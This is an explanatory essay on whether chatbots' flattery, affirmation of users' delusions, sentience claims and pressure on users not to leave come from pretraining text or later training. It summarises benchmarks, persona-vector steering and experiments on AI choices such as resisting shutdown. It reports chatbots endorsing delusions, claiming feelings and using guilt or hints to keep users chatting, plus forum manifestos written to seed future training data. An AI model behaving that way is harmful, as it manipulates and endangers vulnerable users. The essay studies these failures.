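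Which stage matters also depends on the test. After SFT, all three of Yang's models scored lower than their base versions on the pushback test and higher on the other two. Deciding which change is more relevant to dependence would require knowing which score, if any, predicts it. These studies can't show that because none of them tracked users.

A two-turn test also gives a chatbot's earlier messages almost no time to influence its later ones, and this was the strongest influence that *The Dynamics of Delusion* found. Researchers could run the same long simulated conversation with each checkpoint of a model such as OLMo 3, and record when each one starts to claim sentience, endorse a delusion or object to a goodbye. Base models would be hard to include, since many cannot keep to the question for even one reply.

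## Pretraining text and the characters a model can play

A base model that cannot stay on a question can still write convincingly as a guru, because its pretraining text contains so many gurus. If the flatterers, jealous companions and awakened machines all come from that text, a developer who changes only the rewards will not remove their source. Researchers have looked for these characters in base models' writing, in conversations between chatbots and in models' internal activity. One team has also pretrained models on different amounts of text about AI, which is the most direct test of whether such text changes behaviour.

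### How a prompt or an example selects a character

A model that continues a story about two coworkers who want the same job has to keep track of what each of them knows and wants. Marks and colleagues argue that a model uses the same ability when it plays a chatbot. The developer gives it a transcript in which a user speaks to an "Assistant", and the model writes what that Assistant would probably say next. In 2021, Askell and colleagues got a base model to act as a rudimentary assistant by placing 14 helpful conversations before the user's question.

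On this account, a prompt is evidence about who is speaking. In an invented example, a model starts with odds of 1:99 that the Assistant in a transcript is an awakened machine rather than an ordinary assistant. The user writes about spirals and hidden selves, and each message is three times as likely to appear in a story about an awakened machine as in a transcript with an ordinary assistant. Five such messages multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243, raising them to about 2.5:1. The model now writes as the awakened machine about 71 per cent of the time, and each reply in that character is further evidence that the Assistant is one. A well-made seed could shift the odds as much in a single message.

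Marks and colleagues consider it somewhat too strong to say, as some people do, that post-training also works like this. In that view, each example permanently shifts the odds, much as a reward gap multiplies the odds of a reply.

The best evidence for the account comes from behaviour that developers had no reason to reward. In one test, researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, including words about not revealing its secret goal. The model completed the sentence with "making paperclips", a stock example in writing about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged that goal. It is more likely that the model represented the Assistant as an AI and gave it the kind of secret goal that AIs have in stories.

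Lu and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity that sets the Assistant apart from other characters. The same pattern exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Some conversations, including emotional ones, moved the model away from this pattern, and it then behaved less like an assistant. This could help explain why strange characters appear in long, intimate conversations, even if nobody rewarded the model for playing them.

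### Objections to the account

A commenter on the post by Marks and colleagues complained that they could have counted most of their evidence as support no matter how it had come out. One of their main examples is that a model trained to write insecure code also starts to express a wish to harm people. They explain this by saying that someone who slips security holes into code is more likely to be malicious. The commenter argued that if the model had stayed harmless, Marks and colleagues could have said that most insecure code comes from careless but decent programmers.

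One of the post's authors replied that the code in those experiments does not look careless, and estimated that about a sixth of the examples give everyone full access to a file when the user has not asked for that. The critic still disagreed, but admitted that another result was harder to explain away. A model trained to use obsolete names for birds began to answer as if it were the 19th century, and claimed that the United States had 38 states.

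The critic is right that predictions made in advance would be stronger evidence. For example, the account predicts that a model pretrained without stories about machines becoming conscious would claim to be sentient less often, even after the same post-training.

Another commenter doubted that GPT-4o's behaviour came from pretraining, because some of its parasitic interactions plausibly had no precedent in the text. The commenter thought the model had learned a lot about maximising engagement during post-training. Little writing from before 2025 can have shown a chatbot composing prompts for its user to post on Reddit, but a model can combine a cult leader's talk of a mission with a fictional robot's fear of being switched off. The lack of an exact precedent therefore does not rule out pretraining as the source, and it does not show that GPT-4o had an engagement reward.

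A third objection is that the account fits character-trained models poorly. This one is harder to answer with examples of borrowed behaviour. Developers now train some chatbots at length on a character they have designed. Marks and colleagues themselves note that some traits they might want in Claude, such as being comfortable with having no lasting memory, rarely appear in fiction. Training that teaches such traits does more than select among characters the model learned in pretraining.

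Post-training also seems to change more than what a model writes as the Assistant. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a task the model likes and one it dislikes. In one version, the model wrote "heads", which led to the task it likes, 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent of the time. Its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal odds. Other researchers have found a small number of internal features that exist only in post-trained models, some of them linked to questions about the model's emotions. A chatbot's claims about its feelings may therefore come partly from post-training as well as from stories about robots.

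Marks and colleagues also describe how an engagement reward could work through characters that have no interest in engagement. A model trained on such a reward might learn to keep several characters available, estimate the probability that the user is getting bored, and switch characters when it gets too high. A man who tires of a helpful physics tutor would then get an admiring disciple, and later perhaps a spirit who has been waiting for him. He would stay longer, even though none of the characters would be trying to keep him there. This is a thought experiment, and they do not report finding such a mechanism in any chatbot. But if one existed, both explanations would be right, because the characters would come from pretraining and the choice between them from the engagement reward.

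### Awakened characters before GPT-4o

John David Pressman, who writes about the psychology of language models, cites samples from base models as evidence that mystical and self-aware characters existed before the wave of 2025. The samples are relevant because base models have not been trained on approval or engagement. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, traces the characters' descent through earlier chatbots, starting with LaMDA, which a Google engineer publicly declared sentient in 2022, and then Sydney, the character of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that told a journalist in 2023 that it loved him.

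Base-model samples can show what a model learned from text alone, but LaMDA and Sydney cannot, because their developers had already adapted them for conversation. The two chatbots do show that a chatbot could profess love or seem conscious to its users long before OpenAI's 2025 updates.

"Descent" can also mean two things. Later models may have learned how an unhappy chatbot talks from articles about Sydney and transcripts of its conversations. Marks and colleagues think something like this happens, since information about earlier chatbots appears to influence the characters that current ones play. Alternatively, the chatbots may resemble one another only because they all learned from the same science fiction. If later models copied Sydney, they should show traces such as its particular phrases, since a common source would explain only shared themes.

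People who take the second view think the mystical texts repeat existing tropes. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* offers a possible counterexample. Lopez noticed that spiral personas often used the word "ache" for what she took to be their lack of existence after a chat ends, and she knew of no such trope in stories about AI. She had not yet established whether the personas arrived at the word independently or copied it from one another. Lovers and mystics also write about aching for what they lack, so a model could have learned this use of the word from their writing.

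Lopez also gave several models a message made of emojis and symbols, and told them only that it was meant for an AI. Most gave it a loosely similar meaning, about cycles, unconfined thought and repair. But Kimi K2 took it to be about keeping human imagination safe while machines help people think, and Claude Sonnet 4 usually denied that it meant anything. Companies pretrain on similar text, so their models probably learned similar associations for symbols like a chain or a spiral, which could explain the partial agreement without a private language among AIs.

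Samples such as Pressman's show what a base model can write, but not how often it does so. If a model writes mystical text in 1 per cent of its continuations, a person who generates 1,000 will have about ten to post, and readers who see only those ten could easily think that the model writes little else. A prompt about a mind in the void also makes a mystical continuation more likely. To measure how often a model writes this way, a researcher would have to choose ordinary openings in advance, publish every continuation and have someone who does not know which model wrote them count the mystical ones.

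Pressman's correspondence also suggests that pretraining alone doesn't explain the problem. In his July 2025 essay *on chatgpt psychosis and llm sycophancy*, he writes that he often hears from people who have been frightened by a chatbot, and that "it's always ChatGPT specifically". If every company's base model can produce these characters, something else must explain why he hears only about ChatGPT. Part of the reason may be that so many people used it.

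### Two chatbots and no user

Some of the best-known mystical conversations were between two copies of Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic let talk freely to each other without a human. Anthropic described them in the model's system card, a report on its testing published in May 2025. The conversations tended to drift towards consciousness, then gratitude and spiritual themes, and some ended in emojis or near silence. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor, meaning a state that conversations drift into from many starting points, and said it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way.

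Lopez believes this was the same phenomenon as the spiral personas. The themes are similar, but the two copies of Claude had no user to harm and no forum to post on, so their conversations were not parasitic by her definition.

This result is hard to explain if chatbots speak of awakening only as a tactic to keep a person interested, because no person was there. However, a trained habit can persist when its original purpose is absent. Both copies had been through post-training, and each received the other's messages where a user's would normally appear, so a model that had learned to respond warmly to users would respond warmly to its copy.

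Two such models talking to each other can greatly amplify a slight tendency. In an invented example, each copy replies with 10 per cent more enthusiasm than it has just received, so after 30 messages the enthusiasm is about 17 times what it was at the start. If one copy is replaced by a person who replies with 20 per cent less enthusiasm than he receives, each exchange multiplies the enthusiasm by 1.1 × 0.8, or 0.88, and it fades. Ordinary users may rarely see this amplification because they change the subject or leave the conversation. But when a user is as enthusiastic as the chatbot, the enthusiasm grows as it does between two copies.

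The experiment doesn't show where the 10 per cent comes from. It could come from pretraining text, from example replies written in a warm style, or from raters who liked warmth. Anthropic says it did not intend the spiritual conversations, but it also says it trains Claude to be warm and empathetic, and that training could have caused them by accident. Pretraining probably has more to do with why the conversations become spiritual, since two copies of Claude with no other task may well discuss their own existence, and writing about minds doing that is often spiritual.

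Researchers could narrow this down by pairing two copies of each checkpoint of an open model. If the copies taken after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) ended up in the same state, preference optimisation would not be needed to produce it. Base models would again be hard to include.

### Persona directions inside the model

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, avoided this problem by examining the model's internal activity. They studied evil, sycophancy, rudeness and humour in 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 3's 7-billion-parameter model.

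For the evil trait, they gave the model a description of a man called Alex who intends to cause harm, and had it continue a situation such as Alex finding his neighbour's wallet. Another description made Alex harmless. GPT-4.1-mini scored the continuations, and the researchers kept only coherent ones that showed the intended character. They averaged the model's internal activity over each set of continuations and subtracted the harmless average from the evil one. The result, v, is the persona vector for evil. To steer a model, they add some of this vector to its activity as it writes:

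new activity = old activity + c × μ × v / |v|

Here |v| is the length of v, μ is the typical size of the model's activity at that layer, and c sets the strength. This example uses two numbers, though real activity consists of thousands. If the evil average is (3, 1) and the harmless average is (1, 2), then v is (2, −1), with length about 2.24. With μ at 10 and c at 0.2, the researchers would add a step of length 2 in that direction, or about (1.79, −0.89).

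Directions that worked appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of OLMo 3's pretraining. They may have existed earlier, but the method can only find them once the model can write coherent text. After 12 billion tokens, the evil direction was already about as effective as it would ever be, whereas the humour direction had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Directions taken from early checkpoints could still steer the chatbot after all its post-training.

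The early directions were rough versions of the later ones. The earliest had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the direction at the end of pretraining, where 1 means two directions are identical and 0 means they are at right angles. Two random directions in thousands of dimensions would score close to 0, so 0.3 indicates a real relationship but also a lot of later change. The content of OLMo 3's sycophantic continuations changed too. Avoiding direct criticism became less common as pretraining went on, while emotional validation, the kind of flattery that features most in accounts of dependence, was rare throughout.

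Directions for evil that the researchers took from dialogues or stories, instead of descriptions of Alex, also worked on the other kinds of text. On average, they raised the evil score by about 10 to 13 points out of 100, from a baseline of 1.6. The team repeated the main analysis on Apertus, the Swiss model, and found usable directions at its earliest available checkpoint, 1.4 per cent of the way through pretraining. But most of its evil directions had almost no effect on the finished chatbot unless they came from late in pretraining.

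Moskvoretskii and colleagues go further than their results when they conclude that pretraining sets the persona and that post-training "only tunes its volume". OLMo 3 also had a direction for rudeness very early, but SFT made it much less effective. A model can evidently have a direction for a trait without showing that trait by default, so an early direction for sycophancy does not explain why a finished chatbot flatters people. How strongly the finished chatbot shows the trait is what matters to someone harmed by it.

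They also report that the evil and sycophantic directions lost much of their effect during DPO, which they call suppression. Yet OLMo 3 scored slightly higher after DPO on all three of Yang and colleagues' sycophancy tests. The two results may be compatible, because Moskvoretskii's team measured the difference between a model's score with steering and without it. If steering raises a model's score from 10 to 60 before DPO and from 40 to 60 afterward, the effect falls from 50 points to 20, even though the model has become more sycophantic without steering.

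Yao and colleagues think the early directions are consistent with their finding that every base model defers to claims in a prompt. Neither team looked for a direction that makes a model claim to have awakened or object when a user says goodbye. The same method could find one if a base model can play such a character from a description.

### Pretraining on different text about AI

Steering shows that a model can represent a character, but it doesn't show which text taught the model to do so. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of text about AI by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in that text. Each model was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of more carefully selected material.

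One version used the ordinary text. For another, the researchers removed the 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data that discussed AI or presented other non-human intelligences in a bad light, and repeated other documents to fill the gap. For two more, they kept the ordinary text and added invented documents, such as news articles, research papers and science fiction, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. The AIs in these documents behaved badly for one version and well for the other.

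The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios in which an AI assistant must choose between two actions. In one scenario, the assistant designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the assistant's own. The table shows how often each base model chose the bad action. The first set of scenarios came from sources such as blog posts and podcasts, and the invented documents covered similar situations. The second set came from textbooks, and the researchers wrote no documents for it.

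| Text about AI in pretraining | Scenarios like those in the added documents | Textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

This is good evidence that models learn how to act as an AI from what they read about AIs. The documents about good behaviour had by far the largest effect, and it extended to scenarios they did not cover. Those about bad behaviour had a modest effect that did not extend to the textbook scenarios, perhaps because ordinary text already describes many machines that behave badly. The effect of removing text about AI is harder to interpret because the filter also removed neutral and favourable writing.

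All four models then went through identical SFT and DPO. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose the bad action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. Much of the difference therefore remained. But the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs now behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct in post-training.

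In the main experiment by Tice's team, descriptions of malign AIs made the finished assistant less malign, although Marks and colleagues cite the work as showing the opposite. Their summary better fits other runs, in which the team added the descriptions only towards the end of base-model training and the harm outlasted post-training. Examples of good AIs also worked when added late. After post-training, the model that received them throughout training chose the bad action 13.2 per cent of the time, compared with 15.2 per cent for one that received them only in the last 1 per cent of base-model training.

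All these tests measure general misalignment, such as deception, seeking power and resisting shutdown. The scenarios included sycophancy, but the main results combine all the subjects. The team had the resources for only one training run for each version. Each scenario was also a single question with two answers, so a model that always chose the honest option might still tell a lonely user in conversation that it has feelings for him.

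Nobody appears to have run a comparable experiment on dependence or delusion. Researchers could use the same design, removing stories about machines that become sentient and possessive companions from one model's pretraining text and adding them to another's. After giving both models the same post-training, they could hold long simulated conversations with each and count how often it claimed to be sentient or discouraged the user from leaving. If the two behaved alike, the pretraining explanation would be much less plausible.

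### Spiral texts in later training data

The people and chatbots behind the spiral texts may already have started an uncontrolled version of that experiment. According to *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, many of the manifestos they posted were explicitly meant to put the spiral ideology into future models' training data. Lopez advised AI companies to leave such material out.

The route is plausible, because companies pretrain on web pages and forum threads, and models can learn behaviour from statements about themselves. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many versions of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." When they later told the model that it was Pangolin, it answered in German, although they had given it no examples of Pangolin doing so. A manifesto that describes ChatGPT as conscious and longing to be remembered is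 the same kind of statement.

However, there may be too little of this text to matter. Lopez's highest guess was 10,000 cases. If each of those people had posted 100,000 words, the total would be a billion words, or roughly 1.3 billion tokens. That is about 0.013 per cent of a 10-trillion-token corpus, less than a seventieth of the share that Tice and colleagues used. Even at that larger share, their documents about badly behaved AIs had only a modest effect. But they say it is still an open question whether the effect depends on the share or whether a fixed number of documents is enough. Documents also influenced their base models more when they came late in training, so the manifestos might have a larger effect if a company finished training on recent web text.

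Contamination cannot have caused the first wave, because the surge began in early April 2025 and, in Lopez's typical case, the manifestos did not start to appear until May. There is little evidence that it has caused a later wave either. Seeds brought out spiral personas in ChatGPT 5 about half the time, but they might have worked just as well on a model that had not been trained on any spiral texts.

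A better test would compare base models from the same developer, some with training text that ends before April 2025 and some with text that ends after it. If the later models are contaminated, they should write more about spirals, flames and "Flamebearers", a title that the personas give to their users, when all the models are given the same openings about an AI describing itself. Other stories about conscious machines would be weaker evidence, because those were common long before. For models with public training data, researchers could search the text and count the manifestos.

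If contamination does turn out to be a problem, adding good examples may be a better remedy than removing the texts. Lopez also wanted companies to leave out all discussion of consciousness, so that a model's claims about itself would be more informative. But in the experiments by Tice and colleagues, adding good examples worked much better than removing text about AI, though this lowered average scores on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points. A developer could add stories in which a user tells a chatbot that it has awakened, and the chatbot kindly explains why it can't confirm that and asks when the user last slept.

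## Comparisons of released chatbots

Companies pretrain their chatbots on similar text. If that text alone determined how a chatbot treats a user who is deluded or trying to leave, chatbots from different companies should respond to the same messages in much the same way. If their responses differ greatly, something after pretraining probably determines how strongly a chatbot encourages delusion or dependence.

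The inference is uncertain because companies keep their pretraining data private, so it may differ more than outsiders assume. Their models also differ in size, and apps give their chatbots system prompts, which can change behaviour without any training. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), 22 adults talked for a month to a companion chatbot that followed hidden strategies, and some participants felt "pushed" when it kept probing.

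Training on other chatbots' replies makes rival products resemble one another, so a small difference between two chatbots wouldn't prove that pretraining was responsible for the behavior they share. A large difference shows that the cause came after pretraining, but not whether it was example replies, ratings, an engagement reward or a system prompt.

### Tests with simulated users

In August 2025 the AI researcher Sam Paech published Spiral-Bench, a test in which the model Kimi K2 plays a trusting "seeker" who chases conspiracy theories, develops grand ideas or shows signs of mania. Each chatbot has 30 conversations of 20 turns with the seeker. GPT-5 judges every reply, giving credit for contradicting or calming the user and deducting points for flattery, escalation and claims of consciousness. GPT-5 scored highest at the launch, with 87 points out of 100, according to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench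 shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*. DeepSeek-R1-0528, which told a user to smear blood from a pricked finger on a tuning fork, scored lowest, with 22.4.

Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025), in *The Psychogenic Machine*, used fixed scripts instead. Their test, psychosis-bench, put eight chatbots through 16 scenarios of 12 user messages each, written by a clinician. GPT-4o-mini graded replies from 0, for challenging a delusion, to 2, for agreeing with it or adding to it. Claude Sonnet 4 had the best average, 0.26, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the worst, 1.34. GPT-4o averaged 1.08 and GPT-5 averaged 0.42. In one scenario, a lonely user wants to withdraw from their family, who have found the chats, and one chatbot called this "a brilliant and healthy strategy". The chatbots confirmed delusions more readily when the user hinted at them than when the user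 stated them outright.

Hua (2025), in *AI Induced Psychosis*, tested 11 models with nine invented users, who each sent 12 messages. Grok-4 played the users and graded the replies on measures such as how much they pushed back and whether they confirmed delusions. DeepSeek-v3 was among the worst. It told a user with frostbite, who believed he was escaping a simulation, that he was not dying but "upgrading". Kimi K2 rejected delusions most firmly, although Hua notes that a manual for treating psychosis advises against such blunt confrontation.

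The chatbots differ widely, but their ranking depends on the user they are tested with. Claude Sonnet 4 came first on psychosis-bench and did very well in Hua's test, yet it scored below GPT-4o on Spiral-Bench. Hua suspects that Claude could more easily recognise his invented users as unwell, because most had suffered a blow such as a divorce or the loss of a job. Using Kimi K2 instead of Grok-4 to play the user seemed to make no difference. But when he pasted messages from Spiral-Bench into Claude's own app, Claude went along with them.

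In *AI Craziness Notes*, the blogger thezvi calls the Spiral-Bench character a "would-be internet crackpot", which would also fit the man with the new law of gravity. A chatbot may learn to respond well to a person in crisis without learning to question an excited person's claims, so no single test can show how likely it is to encourage delusions in general.

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab simulated users to study how conversations with chatbots become harmful. As Wong reports in *The Chatbot-Delusion Crisis*, they started from 18 publicly reported cases in which a chatbot had worsened someone's psychosis, depression, anorexia or another condition. A language model then played similar users in more than 2,000 scenarios. A researcher with a background in psychology checked a random sample for plausibility, and another model sorted the harms into types. Because the study was designed to classify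 harms, it is less useful for comparing companies. The scenarios are also less varied than their number suggests, averaging about 110 for each original case.

### Whether the simulations can be trusted

These tests use simulated users, who cannot become deluded. In psychosis-bench, the user's scripted messages become more delusional whatever the chatbot replies, and Hua told Grok-4 to let the character it played deteriorate. The tests therefore measure what a chatbot says to someone whose delusions are getting worse, but not whether a better reply would have stopped the decline.

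GPT-5 ranked itself first when it judged Spiral-Bench, which raises another doubt about the model judges. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, checked this by having people grade the replies as well. They used 14 of Spiral-Bench's opening prompts to run 56 conversations of 20 turns with GPT-4o and GPT-5, again with Kimi K2 as the user. Two research assistants graded each conversation, and their scores agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41 across the eight behaviours. Each agreed more closely with GPT-5's grades than with the other's. The main results were the same whoever did the grading, so GPT-5's advantage over GPT-4o is not due only to GPT-5 favouring itself as a judge.

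Kirgis and colleagues are less confident in the simulated user, which nobody had calibrated against real conversations. In one chat, the simulated user agreed to call a crisis line and then kept sending messages, apparently from the ambulance and the hospital.

They also found that the way researchers reach a chatbot affects its score. Most tests use the API, a connection for software developers, whereas most people use the app. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the ChatGPT app, and in the app it referred users to outside help 40 times as often. OpenAI says the API versions match those in ChatGPT. If so, the difference came from the system prompt, filters or other parts of the app. GPT-5 showed a smaller gap in the opposite direction, so researchers cannot correct API results by assuming that apps are always safer.

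A ranking based on the API may therefore not hold for the products people use. *Syco-bench*, a test of flattery and deference, partly deals with this by scoring each model with and without the system prompt from its company's website.

### Newer models and real conversations

The most recent of these comparisons, *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), uses real chat logs instead of simulated users. It takes 589 stretches of conversation, most of them about 20 messages long, from the logs of 18 of the 19 people in Moore's earlier study. For each user message, 16 models received the conversation up to that point and wrote the next reply. Their replies were not added to the conversation, so every model received the same history. GPT-5.1 then judged whether each reply showed a given behaviour.

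| Model | Endorses a delusion | Claims or implies sentience | Expresses romantic interest | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5% | 18.1% | 35.2% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 45.4% | 50.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.1% | 40.8% | 47.7% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 21.1% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 31.1% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 59.2% | 37.4% |
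| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 71.9% | 37.4% |
| Original replies | 85.4% | 81.1% | 90.8% | 28.0% |

The researchers chose the conversations because the original chatbot had shown the behaviour in question, so the percentages are far higher than an ordinary user would see. This selection also helps explain why GPT-4o's new replies were so much better than the original ones, most of which it had also written. If a chatbot endorses delusions in only some conversations, and researchers keep the worst, its new replies to those conversations will usually look better. Moore and colleagues add that the original chats may have involved memory, a system prompt or a different version of GPT-4o.

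A delusion is often well established before the tested model's first reply, so the test mainly measures whether the model will continue a delusional spiral. A model could do badly on the test even if it would never start one. The earlier replies in the conversation also come from another chatbot, and may lead the model into behaviour it would seldom show on its own.

Across the 16 models, the share of replies that endorsed a delusion ranged from 0.2 per cent for GPT-5.4 Mini to 62.3 per cent for Grok 4.20. Errors by the judge, GPT-5.1, are unlikely to explain this gap. Its ratings matched those of the majority of human raters about 80 per cent of the time on the behaviours tested, and if it had often wrongly labelled replies as endorsing delusions, no model could have scored as low as 0.2 per cent. It might be lenient towards other OpenAI models, but that would not explain the gap between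 Claude Opus 4.7, at 12.3 per cent, and Grok 4.20.

Model size does not explain the gap well either. The three sizes of GPT-5.4 endorsed delusions in 0.2 to 4.0 per cent of replies, and the three Claude models did so in 11.9 to 15.2 per cent, so models from one company resemble each other despite their different sizes. But they may share pretraining text as well as later training, and the resemblance alone does not show which is responsible.

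A low rate of endorsing delusions can also be misleading. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from Alibaba, endorsed delusions in only 9.0 per cent of replies, but it discouraged self-harm in just 5.7 per cent of the relevant ones. A larger Qwen model's reasoning often treated the conversation as fiction or role-play, which suggests how some of the failures happen. In one case, its reasoning was that it should not claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense" but was alive within the story, although the user may not have thought that it was a story.

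Even GPT-5.4 became less safe with a longer conversation history. Adding the 350 messages that came before the selected stretch raised its rate of failing to discourage self-harm from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent, which suggests that long conversations partly undid whatever training had done to reduce the behaviour.

### Successive versions from one company

Two versions of one company's chatbot usually have more in common than chatbots from rival companies do, because they often share staff, methods and much of their data. Moore and colleagues advise against comparing companies' progress over time, because the companies released their chatbots on different dates.

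OpenAI's GPT-4o endorsed delusions about twice as often as its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo, while the later GPT-5.4 hardly ever did. The version of GPT-4o in this test dates from November 2024, several months before Lopez's surge of cases, and it already continued a delusion that another version had helped to build. If this tendency predated the updates of spring 2025, those updates may have mattered more for how readily GPT-4o started delusions, which this test does not measure.

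The odds of endorsing a delusion fell by a factor of about 48 from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4. Changes to the pretraining text may have contributed. But when Tice and colleagues added documents about well-behaved AIs to a model's pretraining text, the base model's odds of choosing a bad action fell by a factor of about eight. The comparison is rough because they measured different behaviour, but changes to pretraining text would need a much larger effect than this deliberate one to explain the whole drop.

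A company's newer models are not necessarily safer than its older ones. At Google, the rate of endorsing delusions fell from 59.8 per cent in Gemini 2.5 Pro to 32.1 per cent in Gemini 3.1 Pro, but rose from 47.7 to 61.9 per cent in the smaller Flash-Lite models.

In the most informative comparison, Kirgis and colleagues compared their API results from early October 2025 with Paech's from mid-August. Both sets of results used the same 14 opening prompts and were graded by GPT-5. GPT-4o scored roughly the same both times, which suggests that the test had not changed much. GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as protective behaviour in August, but by October the ratio had reversed. OpenAI is unlikely to have pretrained a new model in that time and released it under the same name, so further training or new hidden instructions are more plausible explanations. OpenAI announced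 an update that October to help the model recognise distress.

GPT-5's poor August result and its first place on Spiral-Bench that month seem to conflict, but they may have come from different versions of the model. OpenAI offered more than one version, and Kirgis's team tested the one meant to match ChatGPT.

In the ChatGPT app, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5, but the two referred users to outside help about equally often. GPT-4o's referrals peaked around the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's increased as the conversation went on, so a test of four or five turns would have made GPT-4o look more careful. OpenAI had reduced the support for delusions, but GPT-5 still flattered the user nearly once per turn.

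### How companion apps answer a goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot and then said goodbye. The researchers collected 200 replies to goodbyes from each of six apps and classified them by hand.

Among replies to a goodbye, the share that pressed the user to stay was 59 per cent on PolyBuzz, 57 on Talkie, 31 on Replika, 26.5 on Character.ai and 13.5 on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app, had none. In three collections of real chats, between 11.5 and 23.2 per cent of conversations contained a farewell, and the share was higher in longer conversations. The heaviest users may therefore see these replies most often.

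De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 American adults chat with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. Each person received a randomly assigned type of reply. The table shows how common each tactic was among the apps' manipulative replies, some of which used more than one, and what participants in the experiment did after receiving a reply that used it.

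| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friendly farewell (for comparison) | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Says that leaving will hurt it | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Presses the user to answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
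| Describes holding the user back | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Ignores the goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

Every tactic tested kept people longer than a friendly farewell did. Hints worked by making people curious, and several tactics made people angry enough to write back. Enjoyment did not explain the effect. In a sample of those who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and many were polite about it, including one who reassured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough".

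The effects show that a chatbot can keep people in a conversation without pleasing them, so training that rewards engagement could teach it to discourage users from leaving. They are not evidence of dependence, because they lasted a minute or two and followed a goodbye that the researchers had told people to send.

The frequencies fit that explanation less well. A reward for longer conversations should favour hints, which kept people in the chat more than twice as long as complaints or pleas did, yet the apps used complaints and pleas far more often. Chai's developers had also published experiments with a reward for keeping users talking, but Chai had the lowest rate of the five apps that used these tactics. Its chatbots may have changed since those experiments in 2023, and the other apps may use similar rewards that they haven't published. But a chatbot's attempts to stop users leaving are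 at least not a reliable sign that it was trained with an engagement reward.

Fiction and character descriptions are another possible source. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and Character.ai advertises millions of user-created characters. A chatbot playing a possessive boyfriend who grabs the user's arm may be following its character description. Differences between the apps could then partly reflect which characters their users like.

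Flourish shows that a companion chatbot built on a language model can avoid clingy replies. It gave none in 200 attempts, so its true rate in chats like these is probably below about 1.5 per cent. De Freitas and colleagues had predicted this result because Flourish focuses on well-being and belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to consider more than profit. Flourish also sold no premium extras at the time.

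Flourish's business model may well be the underlying reason, but that doesn't explain how the company achieved the result. Flourish may use a different model, train it differently, filter its replies or instruct it to let people leave. It also offers a single supportive companion rather than a catalogue of characters. Researchers could separate some of these causes by running Flourish's system prompt on the model behind PolyBuzz, and a PolyBuzz character on the model behind Flourish.
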